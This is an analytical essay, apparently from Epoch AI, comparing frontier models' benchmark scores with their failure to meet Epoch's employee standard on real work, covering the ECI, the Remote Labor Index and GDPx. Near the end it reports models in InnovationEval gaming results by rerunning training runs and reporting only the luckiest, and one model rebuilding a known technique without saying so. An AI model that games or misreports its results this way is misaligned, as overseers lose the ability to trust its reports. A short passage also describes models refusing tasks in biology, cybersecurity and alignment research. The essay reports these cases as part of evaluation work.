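The price per token can be misleading because Fable 5.2 produces so many tokens. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports measurements that the testing firm Artificial Analysis made for its general index. The model produced 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. An average task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54, and the first word of a response took more than four minutes to appear. O'Shei concludes that the model suits jobs that can run overnight, such as checking software or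 reviewing large numbers of legal documents.

Anthropic also sells a mode that runs 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. If nearly all of those 45 minutes go into generating text, this mode would cut the average task to 18 minutes and raise its cost to about $53. Few people at a research institute would pay for that, because 45 minutes is already a short wait for a report that a colleague would have handed in the next day.

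According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recommends a smaller model, Claude Opus 5.5, for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and the sciences. Some of Epoch's work, such as building an interactive data tool, might qualify, but a chart or a short article probably wouldn't. Anthropic also says testers found Fable 5.2 a clearer communicator than earlier Fable models, which bears directly on office work.

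OpenAI has made claims about office work since September, when it launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the model could fill in online forms, update customer records, do research on the web and draft summaries of it. It said the model could also analyze scientific data, generate plots, and build a website and check that its features worked. The last few items nearly describe Epoch's graphics and data tools.

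But the claim that a model can create a website can be true even if the website is bad. The one Claude Code created for Anson Ho in February had incorrect growth figures. OpenAI's numbers are also compatible with poor work. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra improved more in speed than in quality, and it still missed more than a quarter of the marks.

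GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be strong in most professional fields. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank it first on their benchmark of high-value work but call it bad at software engineering, which matters to Epoch. They describe Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive, and think its price is already too high for many tasks.

### What "none met our employee standard" covers

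Hong summarized the November result in one sentence: "None met our employee standard, including the two that top our ECI." The rest of the summary is a line about what Epoch tested. The summary names only two of the six models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and gives no scores.

How badly the models did depends on how their results on individual tasks are combined. A model succeeds at a task if it scores 100% on the rubric, but there is more than one way to decide whether it meets the standard across the whole series of tasks.

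The sentence is weakest as a claim if it refers to average scores. No task can score above 100%, so a model averages 100% only if it meets every requirement on every task, and a single missing source line would bring it below that. If Epoch used eleven tasks again, the sentence would be true even if each of the six models did ten of them perfectly and fell short on the other. Epoch would then have had 60 acceptable pieces of work out of 66.

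The strongest reading is that no model produced acceptable work on any task, which would be 0 out of 66. Hong and colleagues described the October results that way.

The sentence could also be about reliability, the word Mantell and Stewart used in October. A model might do a task well once but still fail at it too often for Epoch to stop checking its work. Judging reliability would require repeated attempts or experience from daily use, like Epoch's with its basic charts.

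On every reading, no model could take over the full set of tasks. Only the "0 out of 66" reading rules out that some model passed some task, and it's unclear from Hong's sentence whether that reading is correct. The true number is probably much closer to 0 than to 60. The best average in October was 65%, and going from there to ten perfect tasks in under a month would have been a startling jump. Epoch is unlikely to have summed up such a result by saying that the model didn't meet the standard. One or two passes by Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra are much more plausible.

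One or two passes would matter too. If AI could do a second kind of task in addition to basic charts, someone's weekly work would change, even though the overall finding about the models stayed the same.

### How much the new models may have improved

Failing the standard also doesn't show how much models have improved since October, because a model would fail whether it met 66% or 95% of the requirements. To tell whether Fable 5.2 is better than Fable 5.1 at Epoch's work, one would need to compare their scores on the same tasks and allow for luck.

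If a model's scores on repeated attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between one attempt by Fable 5.1 and one by Fable 5.2 has a standard deviation of about 21 points, which is 15 times the square root of two. The 15-point figure is an assumption, but one bad choice early in an experiment can easily lower a score by that much. Even if the two models were equally good, the newer one would score at least 20 points higher by chance about one time in six. A rise from 60% to 80% on a single graphic would therefore be weak evidence that Anthropic had fixed the model's design sense.

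When scores are averaged over eleven shared tasks, the typical difference due to chance falls to about 6.4 points. A careful reader would want a gap of roughly twice that, or 13 points, before concluding that one model is better than the other on these tasks, so Fable 5.2 would have to score about 78% to be clearly ahead of its predecessor's 65%. If each model made three attempts per task, a gap of about 7 points would be enough.

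Scores for the separate areas are much less reliable, because the eleven tasks are spread over five areas, about two in each. By the same reasoning, a gain on two tasks would have to be about 30 points to be distinguished from noise. If Fable 5.2 scored 15 points above Fable 5.1 in research design and 10 points below it in graphic design, those gaps could easily be noise rather than differences in the models' strengths.

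Marking can also add to the difference. If the markers had become a little stricter since October, the new models would look worse than they are. Epoch could check this with little effort by mixing a few October outputs in with the new ones and seeing whether they got the same marks as before.

### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about using AI, tried Fable 5.2 before its public launch and judged it much more favorably. He called it "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI that matches most human experts on most intellectual work done at a computer. He notes that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, since they involve more than using a computer.

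Mollick started by asking the model for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. On its first attempt, it made a video entirely in code, with a twist at the end. He thought the video was about as good as a human expert could make using only code.

Next, he wanted to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. Fable 5.2 studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps until it could light each key in a chosen color and detect movements of the knob and joystick. Then it wrote six games, one of them about cracking a safe with the knob. They worked the first time, and he found them fun to play.

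In the third trial, which was closer to a job, Mollick told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell people who sell equipment to local governments about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. For the first issue, it read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties. It also wrote a marketing plan, proposed prices, and asked whether it could start sending public records requests.

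Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped the experiment at the demo stage because he worried that the business would take people's money without giving them enough in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on didn't exist yet. The model estimated its own chance of success at 20 to 40%.

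He suspects that he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. The plan may be a good one, but at three hours a week it would need about 156 hours of human work a year. He had asked for twenty minutes a month, or four hours a year, so this is roughly forty times as much.

Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate, in a fun and engaging way, a literature course that W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. The course had 6,000 pages of reading and a final exam that a committee of students called "impossible and inhumane". The finished website covers the 35 major works on Auden's list, what he wrote on the blackboard, and the records he played, and it annotates the poems with his own published remarks. The model used additional agents to criticize every word and check the claims against the sources. Mollick checked the site himself and with other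 advanced AIs, and found no major errors. He thinks it would have taken people months to make.

He did not get it on the first try, though. The first version, a fifteen-week course website with tests, was accurate but dull. When he complained, the model made a children's game in which the player had to ring bells, and he complained again. The model also confidently explained why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered without considering what Auden had said about the poem. It noticed none of these problems by itself but fixed each one within minutes of being told.

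### Why "almost AGI" could still fail at Epoch

The Auden site would have failed if Epoch had marked it after the first attempt, because Mollick had asked for something fun and the result was joyless. This looks a lot like the October failures, in which Fable 5.1 put too much into a graphic and GPT-6 Astra mistook an effect of its own low token budget for a discovery. In all three cases the model did most of the work competently but handed over the result without detecting its flaw.

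Mollick could say what was wrong with such a result in a sentence or two, wait a few minutes, and judge the final site, whereas Epoch gave the models no comments in October. Someone who works with Fable 5.2 all day will mostly remember the good final versions, while someone who marks first attempts will mostly see the flaws, and both views can be accurate.

How much freedom the task allows also matters. Mollick's two clean successes, the video and the keyboard, left nearly everything up to the model. Any impressive video would have done, and six quite different games would have pleased him just as much. An Epoch graphic has to make a particular point to particular readers, even if a different point would be easier to draw, and it has to fit with other graphics that already have a style.

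Mollick wondered whether the trouble with the Auden site came from a difference in taste, his failure to say what he wanted, or a weakness in the AI, and said it is sometimes hard to tell. Epoch's verdict is open to the same doubt. A rubric states what the markers want, but the model may have to infer that from examples and background documents. Epoch could test this by running some tasks twice, once as usual and once with the rubric attached. If Fable 5.2 passed with the rubric, its problem would be guessing what Epoch wants, and longer instructions might solve it. If it still made a cluttered graphic when the rubric ruled out clutter, longer instructions wouldn't help much.

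The two verdicts still partly conflict. Epoch's tasks are intellectual work done at a computer, so they fall within Mollick's definition, and Fable 5.2 did not meet the standard on them. That counts against calling it AGI, but only slightly against calling it "almost" AGI. The definition requires success on most tasks, and Epoch's tests cover only a handful from one unusual workplace. It also requires matching most human experts, and a capable outsider given one attempt at an Epoch graphic, with no colleague to ask, might have had it sent back too.

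A standard that demands every requirement is also bound to be hard on a model whose abilities are as uneven as Mollick found them.

The accounts are hardest to reconcile on research. Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for original academic work on an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship, and Mowshowitz called the result "actually interesting and useful". In October, Epoch had found models good at proposing research directions but poor at turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.2 may be better at this than those models, but the tasks also differ. A model that picks its own problem can choose one it can solve, while a researcher at Epoch usually has to answer the question their project depends on. One good paper also doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would produce one.

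### Mowshowitz's bazooka

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Fable 5.2 will be no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends saving it for tasks that are difficult, very complex or long. He says it solved two open problems in theoretical physics and has become much better at controlling robots.

This hardly conflicts with Epoch's result, because he is comparing models with one another, and the better model for a hard task can still make mistakes that take someone an evening to correct.

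Epoch might find Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.2 at writing a short research report. Mowshowitz observes that Opus 5.5 keeps a small lead on two benchmarks in which a judge evaluates the finished work, much as Epoch's markers do. He still edits his own writing with Opus 5.5, set to its maximum effort, because he finds it "actively better" at that than the newer and more powerful model.

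## Why a record on Epoch's capability index did not mean meeting the standard

Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz prefers for editing, scores 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), five points below Fable 5.2. Epoch calculates a single number for each model, so the ECI can't show that a lower-ranked model is better at a particular job. The calculation also doesn't set a score at which a model is good enough for that job.

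### How Epoch calculates the index

The ECI uses scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Each has to produce a score between 0 and 1, which rules out rankings such as WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI-built websites. Epoch runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from benchmark makers, independent leaderboards and AI companies.

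Most models have taken only a few of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average would favor models that had taken only easy tests. The researchers instead estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using this formula:

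score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. It is shallow if the questions range from easy to hard.

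The following table applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Model at 166 | Model at 169 | Model at 174 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| 165 | 52% | 60% | 71% |
| 200 | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Only the middle benchmark separates the models clearly. The easy one is close to saturation, and the hard one defeats all three.

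A program fits the formula to real results by starting with all models equally capable and all benchmarks equally difficult, then adjusting the numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on a new benchmark, the program raises that benchmark's difficulty, and a good score on it then counts for more. Ho and colleagues think this method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score.

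The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore has to fix two points on the scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water in the same way.

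Both fixed points on the ECI scale are AI models. The calculation doesn't include any employee's work, and no score marks the quality an employer would accept. Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves". Fable 5.2 scored 174, 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than that between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a lot of progress, but it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 can make a chart that Epoch would publish.

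### The scores and the Bayesian revision

In October, Mantell and Stewart scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November. Before these releases, Epoch AI calculated that the best models had gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, the five-point jump is worth about four months of progress.

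These scores move a little because Epoch fits all the models together, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. Lee had put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. After Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page, which compares that older model with others, listed the best ECI score as 173.

Hong counts GPT-6.2 Astra as one of the two top models on the ECI. That puts its score between 169, the previous leaders' score, and Fable 5.2's 174. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the same two models highest on a different general index, with Fable 5.2 first.

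Epoch also switched from a frequentist to a Bayesian method in November. A Bayesian calculation starts with assumptions about which capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible, then uses the benchmark results to calculate how probable each combination is. Epoch can then add up the probabilities of the combinations in which one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, although both have a rounded score of 169, and a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1.

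A gap of three points can be consistent with the 99% even if the two models' ranges overlap, because some of the uncertainty is likely to be common to both. If a hard benchmark is harder than Epoch thinks, every model that did well on it deserves a higher score, and their order may not change. Under the old method, Epoch gave the earlier Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5 with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8, and ranges that wide would overlap for models three points apart.

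The revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. It made comparisons between models more precise but did not add a human standard. The probabilities also depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a score of 59 on its own index and describes GPT-6 Astra as on par with a model that scores 57. This is the reverse of the order Epoch considers more likely.

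### Why Astra and Fable 5.1 could tie at work

Although Epoch was 99% sure that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1, both averaged 65% on its October tasks. The 99% is the probability that Astra has an advantage of any size, and the advantage seems to be small. On the invented benchmark with a difficulty of 165, Astra would score 60% and Fable 5.1 would score 52%. If their mistakes were independent, only Astra would be right on about 28% of the questions, and only Fable 5.1 on about 21%. An employer could therefore be nearly certain that Astra was better overall and still often find that Fable 5.1 did better on a particular task.

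Treating Epoch's tasks as one more benchmark is one way to judge how surprising the tie was. The next table gives the scores the other models should get if the difficulty is set so that GPT-6 Astra gets its actual 65%. Nobody has measured the slope for these tasks, so the table shows results for two possible slopes. FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, seems to have a slope near 0.2, judging by Epoch AI's data for GPT-5 (25% at an ECI of 150) and the weaker Kimi K2 (2% at 135).

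| Model | ECI | Expected work score, slope 0.1 | Expected work score, slope 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 75% | 83% |

Fable 5.1 did better in October than either column predicts. On the earlier assumption about luck, two eleven-task averages typically differ by about six points, so a surplus of seven points would be unremarkable. A surplus of 15 would be harder to attribute to luck, and would suggest that Epoch's tasks require some ability in which Fable 5.1 is stronger than its ECI score indicates.

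Software skill is a plausible explanation. Lee found that Astra led on mathematics, with a record 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI, but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch's tasks include building interactive data tools, for which programming probably matters more than advanced mathematics. Fable 5.1 may have done well enough on those tasks to offset weaker results elsewhere.

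The index itself contains similar mismatches. Ho and colleagues found that their formula accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark but lower on GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. On FrontierMath, Claude Sonnet 4.5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 10% in Epoch AI's data, though their ECI scores ranged from 142.5 to 146.2.

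The October pair shows that a lead on the ECI doesn't guarantee a lead on Epoch's work. But the two models' ECI scores are too close for the comparison to show that the index is unrelated to that work. Models with nearly the same score may do equally well on Epoch's work even if the index is useful for telling strong models from weak ones.

### Epoch's three explanations for the gap

Hong and colleagues think benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work, partly because researchers calibrate benchmarks to past AI models instead of to people. The ECI has the same problem because it combines these benchmarks, and its scale is also fixed relative to models. A record on it therefore shows only that a model has scored higher than the previous leader.

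That explains why nobody should have expected a score of 174 to mean a pass, but not why the models failed. Comparing models with people doesn't explain the failures either. GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval before Ho's February trials, in which other models of the time failed all three tasks.

Another explanation is that benchmarks mostly contain work that is easy to grade, as Ho argued in February. The October results support this. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail in the "more open-ended aspects" of the work. The word "aspects" suggests that a single task can contain both kinds of work. A research report, for example, needs correct calculations and a decision about which of them matter.

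Models would plausibly be better at work that is easy to grade. If a program can check the result, a developer can use it to train the model on a huge number of attempts, and the model can often check its own work before submitting it, as it can on MirrorCode. A model designing a graphic has no such test for whether readers will find it cluttered.

But the open-ended tasks may also be harder, including for people, and Epoch's staff may mark them more strictly. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a way to separate grading from difficulty, which is to judge the same AI-written code twice. Automatic tests checked whether the code worked, and a person judged whether a software project could accept it without substantial extra work. The person also looked for problems that such tests can easily miss, such as missing documentation and poor formatting. Since the code was the same, a difference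 between the two verdicts couldn't come from one task being harder than another.

Epoch could grade each of its data tools in two ways. A program could check that the buttons work and the figures are right, and a member of staff could decide whether to publish the tool. If most tools passed the automatic check but few were good enough to publish, easy grading would explain much of the gap. If most failed both, the models would be worse at building data tools than their benchmark scores suggest.

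Hong and colleagues also blame training aimed at the benchmarks, which they compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI overestimate some models. Epoch's test runs and its use of independent leaderboards keep companies from reporting only their best results, but they do little against training for a benchmark, because that training raises a model's score no matter who runs the test.

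Some evidence suggests that the leading models' progress reflects more than practice for specific tests. Burnham, writing for Epoch AI in August, pointed out that models had improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on them. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. He was less sure how far such skills carry over to work that is hard to check, the kind of work where models fell short at Epoch.

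Training for benchmarks is a more plausible explanation for the open-weight models' results. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their developers optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, and in October these models struggled even with well-defined tasks. But they may also be less capable. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI in October, compared with 171 for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. To show that benchmark training was the cause, Epoch would need an open-weight model that did worse on Epoch's tasks than a closed-weight model with the same general ECI score.

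Epoch's own results best support the explanation about easy grading, because it predicts which parts of the work the models get wrong. None of the three explanations has been tested directly.

### Or the two scores rise together

There may also be no gap to explain. Models may be getting better at Epoch's work at the pace the ECI suggests, and the pass mark may be higher than any model has reached. In the table of expected work scores, Fable 5.2 gets 75% or 83%, which would be a clear improvement on its predecessor but still below the employee standard. The November verdict fits this reading as well as Epoch's three explanations.

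Hong and colleagues seem to accept part of it. They expect AI to reach the 100% threshold on one task after another, as Fable 5.1 had more or less done with basic charts. The ECI has also tracked at least one measure outside its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained about 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, a better fit than they got with GPQA Diamond scores alone.

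Whether models get better at Epoch's work as their benchmark scores rise depends on why those scores rise together. Writing for Epoch AI, Burnham gives two possible explanations. There may be an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, in which case improvement should extend to graphic design and research planning too. Or AI companies may work on many fields separately and make sure each new model improves in all of them. In that case, models could fall further behind on work that companies neglect while the ECI kept rising.

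Testing older models would help settle this more than another comparison of the top models. Epoch could give its current tasks to GPT-5, which has an ECI score of 150, and to several models between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. Based on the table, Fable 5.2 should beat GPT-5 by at least 50 points on these tasks, far more than luck could produce over eleven tasks. If plotting the models' work scores against their ECI scores gave something close to a single S-shaped curve, the ECI would be a good guide to progress on Epoch's work, and a record-setting model would have missed the standard only because the pass mark was high. If work scores stayed around 65% from one generation to the next, the index would be measuring abilities that matter less to Epoch's work.

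Epoch should also plot the well-defined and open-ended requirements separately, because the average could rise even if scores on one kind stayed flat. If easy grading is the main explanation, scores on the well-defined requirements should climb with the ECI while scores on the open-ended ones lag. Benchmark training would cause models from particular developers to repeatedly score below others with the same ECI, especially on new tasks that Epoch hasn't published.

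The slope of such a curve would also matter for planning. The logistic formula never reaches 100%, but an average of 99% would require an ECI of about 209 with a slope of 0.1 and about 189 with a slope of 0.2. If scores rose 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's, reaching 99% would take about two and a half years with the shallower slope and about one year with the steeper. Fable 5.1's October score fits the shallower slope better, but one comparison isn't enough to establish which slope is right.

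## What other tests of professional work found, October 2025 to December 2026

The Remote Labor Index also measures models against a human standard, and its best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Fable 5.2 set that record eight days before Hong reported that the model had not met the human standard in Epoch's tests.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the Remote Labor Index with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. They recruited 358 freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After adding projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each comes with a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. According to the paper, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.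 One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

Three people compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the model succeeded. The model succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the model succeeds, with no partial credit.

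The researchers first tried rubrics but abandoned them because a design could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards. If the same is true at Epoch, a model could one day score 100% on a rubric with a chart that Epoch would not publish.

GPT-5.2 had reached parity with professionals on GDPval but succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. GDPval's judges didn't have to decide whether a client would accept the work. The average freelance project is also about four times as long as the average GDPval task. Many of the projects require a video, a 3D model or a floor plan, while the researchers describe GDPval's tasks as work such as writing, web search and administration.

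### The rise from 6 projects to 99

| Results published | Best model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5 initially scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had finished only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The current score of 15.8%, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, corresponds to 38 of 240 projects. Fable 5 therefore seems to have succeeded on 35 of the first 218 projects and three of the other 22.

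The models' tools improved along with the models. In 2025 the agents used either a computer-use setup from Scale AI or a command line. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety ran Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, and gave them a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. The models had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

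This setup addresses common faults from 2025, when about 18% of submissions had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. One model delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. A critic that opens every file should catch most of these faults, but it can do less about the 46% of submissions that were of poor quality. So some of the rise to 15.8% probably comes from the setup. The choice of model still mattered a lot, since with the same kind of setup Opus 4.8 succeeded on 20 projects and GPT-5.5 on 15.

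The November figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rise from 15.8% to 41.3% in four months reflects the model alone only if Anthropic kept the Center's tools, spending limit and human graders. Even the same dollar limit can buy more work as prices fall. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1. At the new price, $150 spent entirely on output buys 3.75 million tokens instead of 3 million.

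The differences between the three models in Anthropic's table are easier to interpret, as long as the company treated the models alike, and they fit the ECI surprisingly well. Astra and Opus 5.5 both score 169 on the ECI, and they tie here too. Fable 5.2 scores five points higher on the ECI and succeeds about twice as often, at 41.3% compared with 21%. In Epoch's logistic formula, that increase implies a slope of about 0.2, close to the one for FrontierMath. Extending the same curve down to GPT-5, which scores 150 on the ECI, gives a success rate a little under 1%. GPT-5 actually got 1.7%, with the weaker tools of 2025.

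Four models are few to fit a curve to, but this is some evidence that the ECI and the quality of professional work rise together, and that Fable 5.2 is a real improvement at such work even though it missed Epoch's standard.

The index gives much less support to forecasts based on task length, which Anson Ho used for two of his three predictions in February. The Center found that models succeed on long projects about as often as on short ones, or slightly more often. Models can take minutes to finish digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A model that can handle programming work that takes a person a day therefore may not be able to handle design work of the same length.

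### Graders with eleven minutes per project

In 2025 the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a client would accept a piece of work. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to achieve when nearly everything fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of submissions would agree about 94% of the time, while two who each accepted a random 41% would agree only about half the time. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the grading is now that many submissions are good, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex. As a safeguard, they audited every piece of AI work that evaluators had marked as successful.

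Better work is also harder to check. Fable 5's engagement ring looks far better than the rings from earlier models, and only a closer look shows the crude, rounded prongs that hold the stone. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was malformed and had no textures. A grader who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws.

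AI graders make this kind of mistake more often. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on four older models. On newer models it was much too generous:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A leaderboard with an AI judge can therefore identify the best model and still be off by a factor of two or three on how much of its work a client could use. This error also shows why human graders were essential to the 41.3% figure. An automated judge as generous as this one was to Opus 4.8 would give a model 41% when its true rate was 18%.

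### Agents' Last Exam and GDPx

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations, uses code to mark the results. This makes the test easy to repeat on each new model and keeps the marking equally strict each time. But code can only check what someone has specified in advance, so it would probably not have detected that Fable 5.1's graphic for Epoch was too cluttered.

Kan and colleagues criticize Agents' Last Exam and GDPval for covering fields chosen by share of GDP or from a standard catalog of occupations, arguing that AI's effects on the economy are very uneven. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers eleven fields in which they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. SemiAnalysis, the research firm they work for, produced GDPx's 206 tasks with 14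 specialized data partners.

When GDPx came out on November 1, Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4%, although Fable 5.2 ranks higher on the ECI. The gap between them is about six tasks, which could easily be due to luck.

Safety filters make the ranking harder to interpret. Both leading models sometimes refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, or the filters block those tasks, and GDPx counts both against the models. This scoring suits a biology company deciding what to buy, since a refusal gets no work done, but it understates what the models can do. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where a task normally earns all or nothing.

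The low scores on GDPx partly reflect how SemiAnalysis designed it. Kan and colleagues consider its difficulty its main strength, because a hard benchmark will stay useful longer as models improve. SemiAnalysis also sells subscriptions, so it has an interest in owning a benchmark that people still need. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are a better guide to ordinary work in this respect, since their average length matches that of a random sample of Upwork jobs. Neither benchmark covers every kind of work, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team.

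### AI research

Models have also done poorly at carrying out a whole AI research project. In InnovationEval, Epoch's test of whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each, without internet access, to improve on a strong existing training method. Epoch compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

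On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. But it made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that and excluding gains from improper reruns. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and using the luckiest ones. If a technique has no effect but scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reader who sees only that run will think the technique works. The models' reasoning shows that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

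Two newer models, Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned the human technique during training but still didn't match its results. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique without saying so. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Carrying out a research idea was evidently hard for them even when they knew it worked.

InnovationEval is a demanding test because it compares a model's work with a published technique that succeeded, and researchers try many that don't. A capable person with the same computing time might also have failed to match the published technique. The test uses only one paper, so a different one could have given a better or worse result.

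Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with six days and $3,000 of computing for each. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The researchers who had written the papers graded the system's work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026).

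The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, caught its own fabrications and, unlike the models in InnovationEval, didn't game the results. Its research decisions were weaker, as Hong and colleagues also found at Epoch. It settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little, while leaving much of its time and money unspent. Some experts told Nature that tighter controls on the system would fix part of this.

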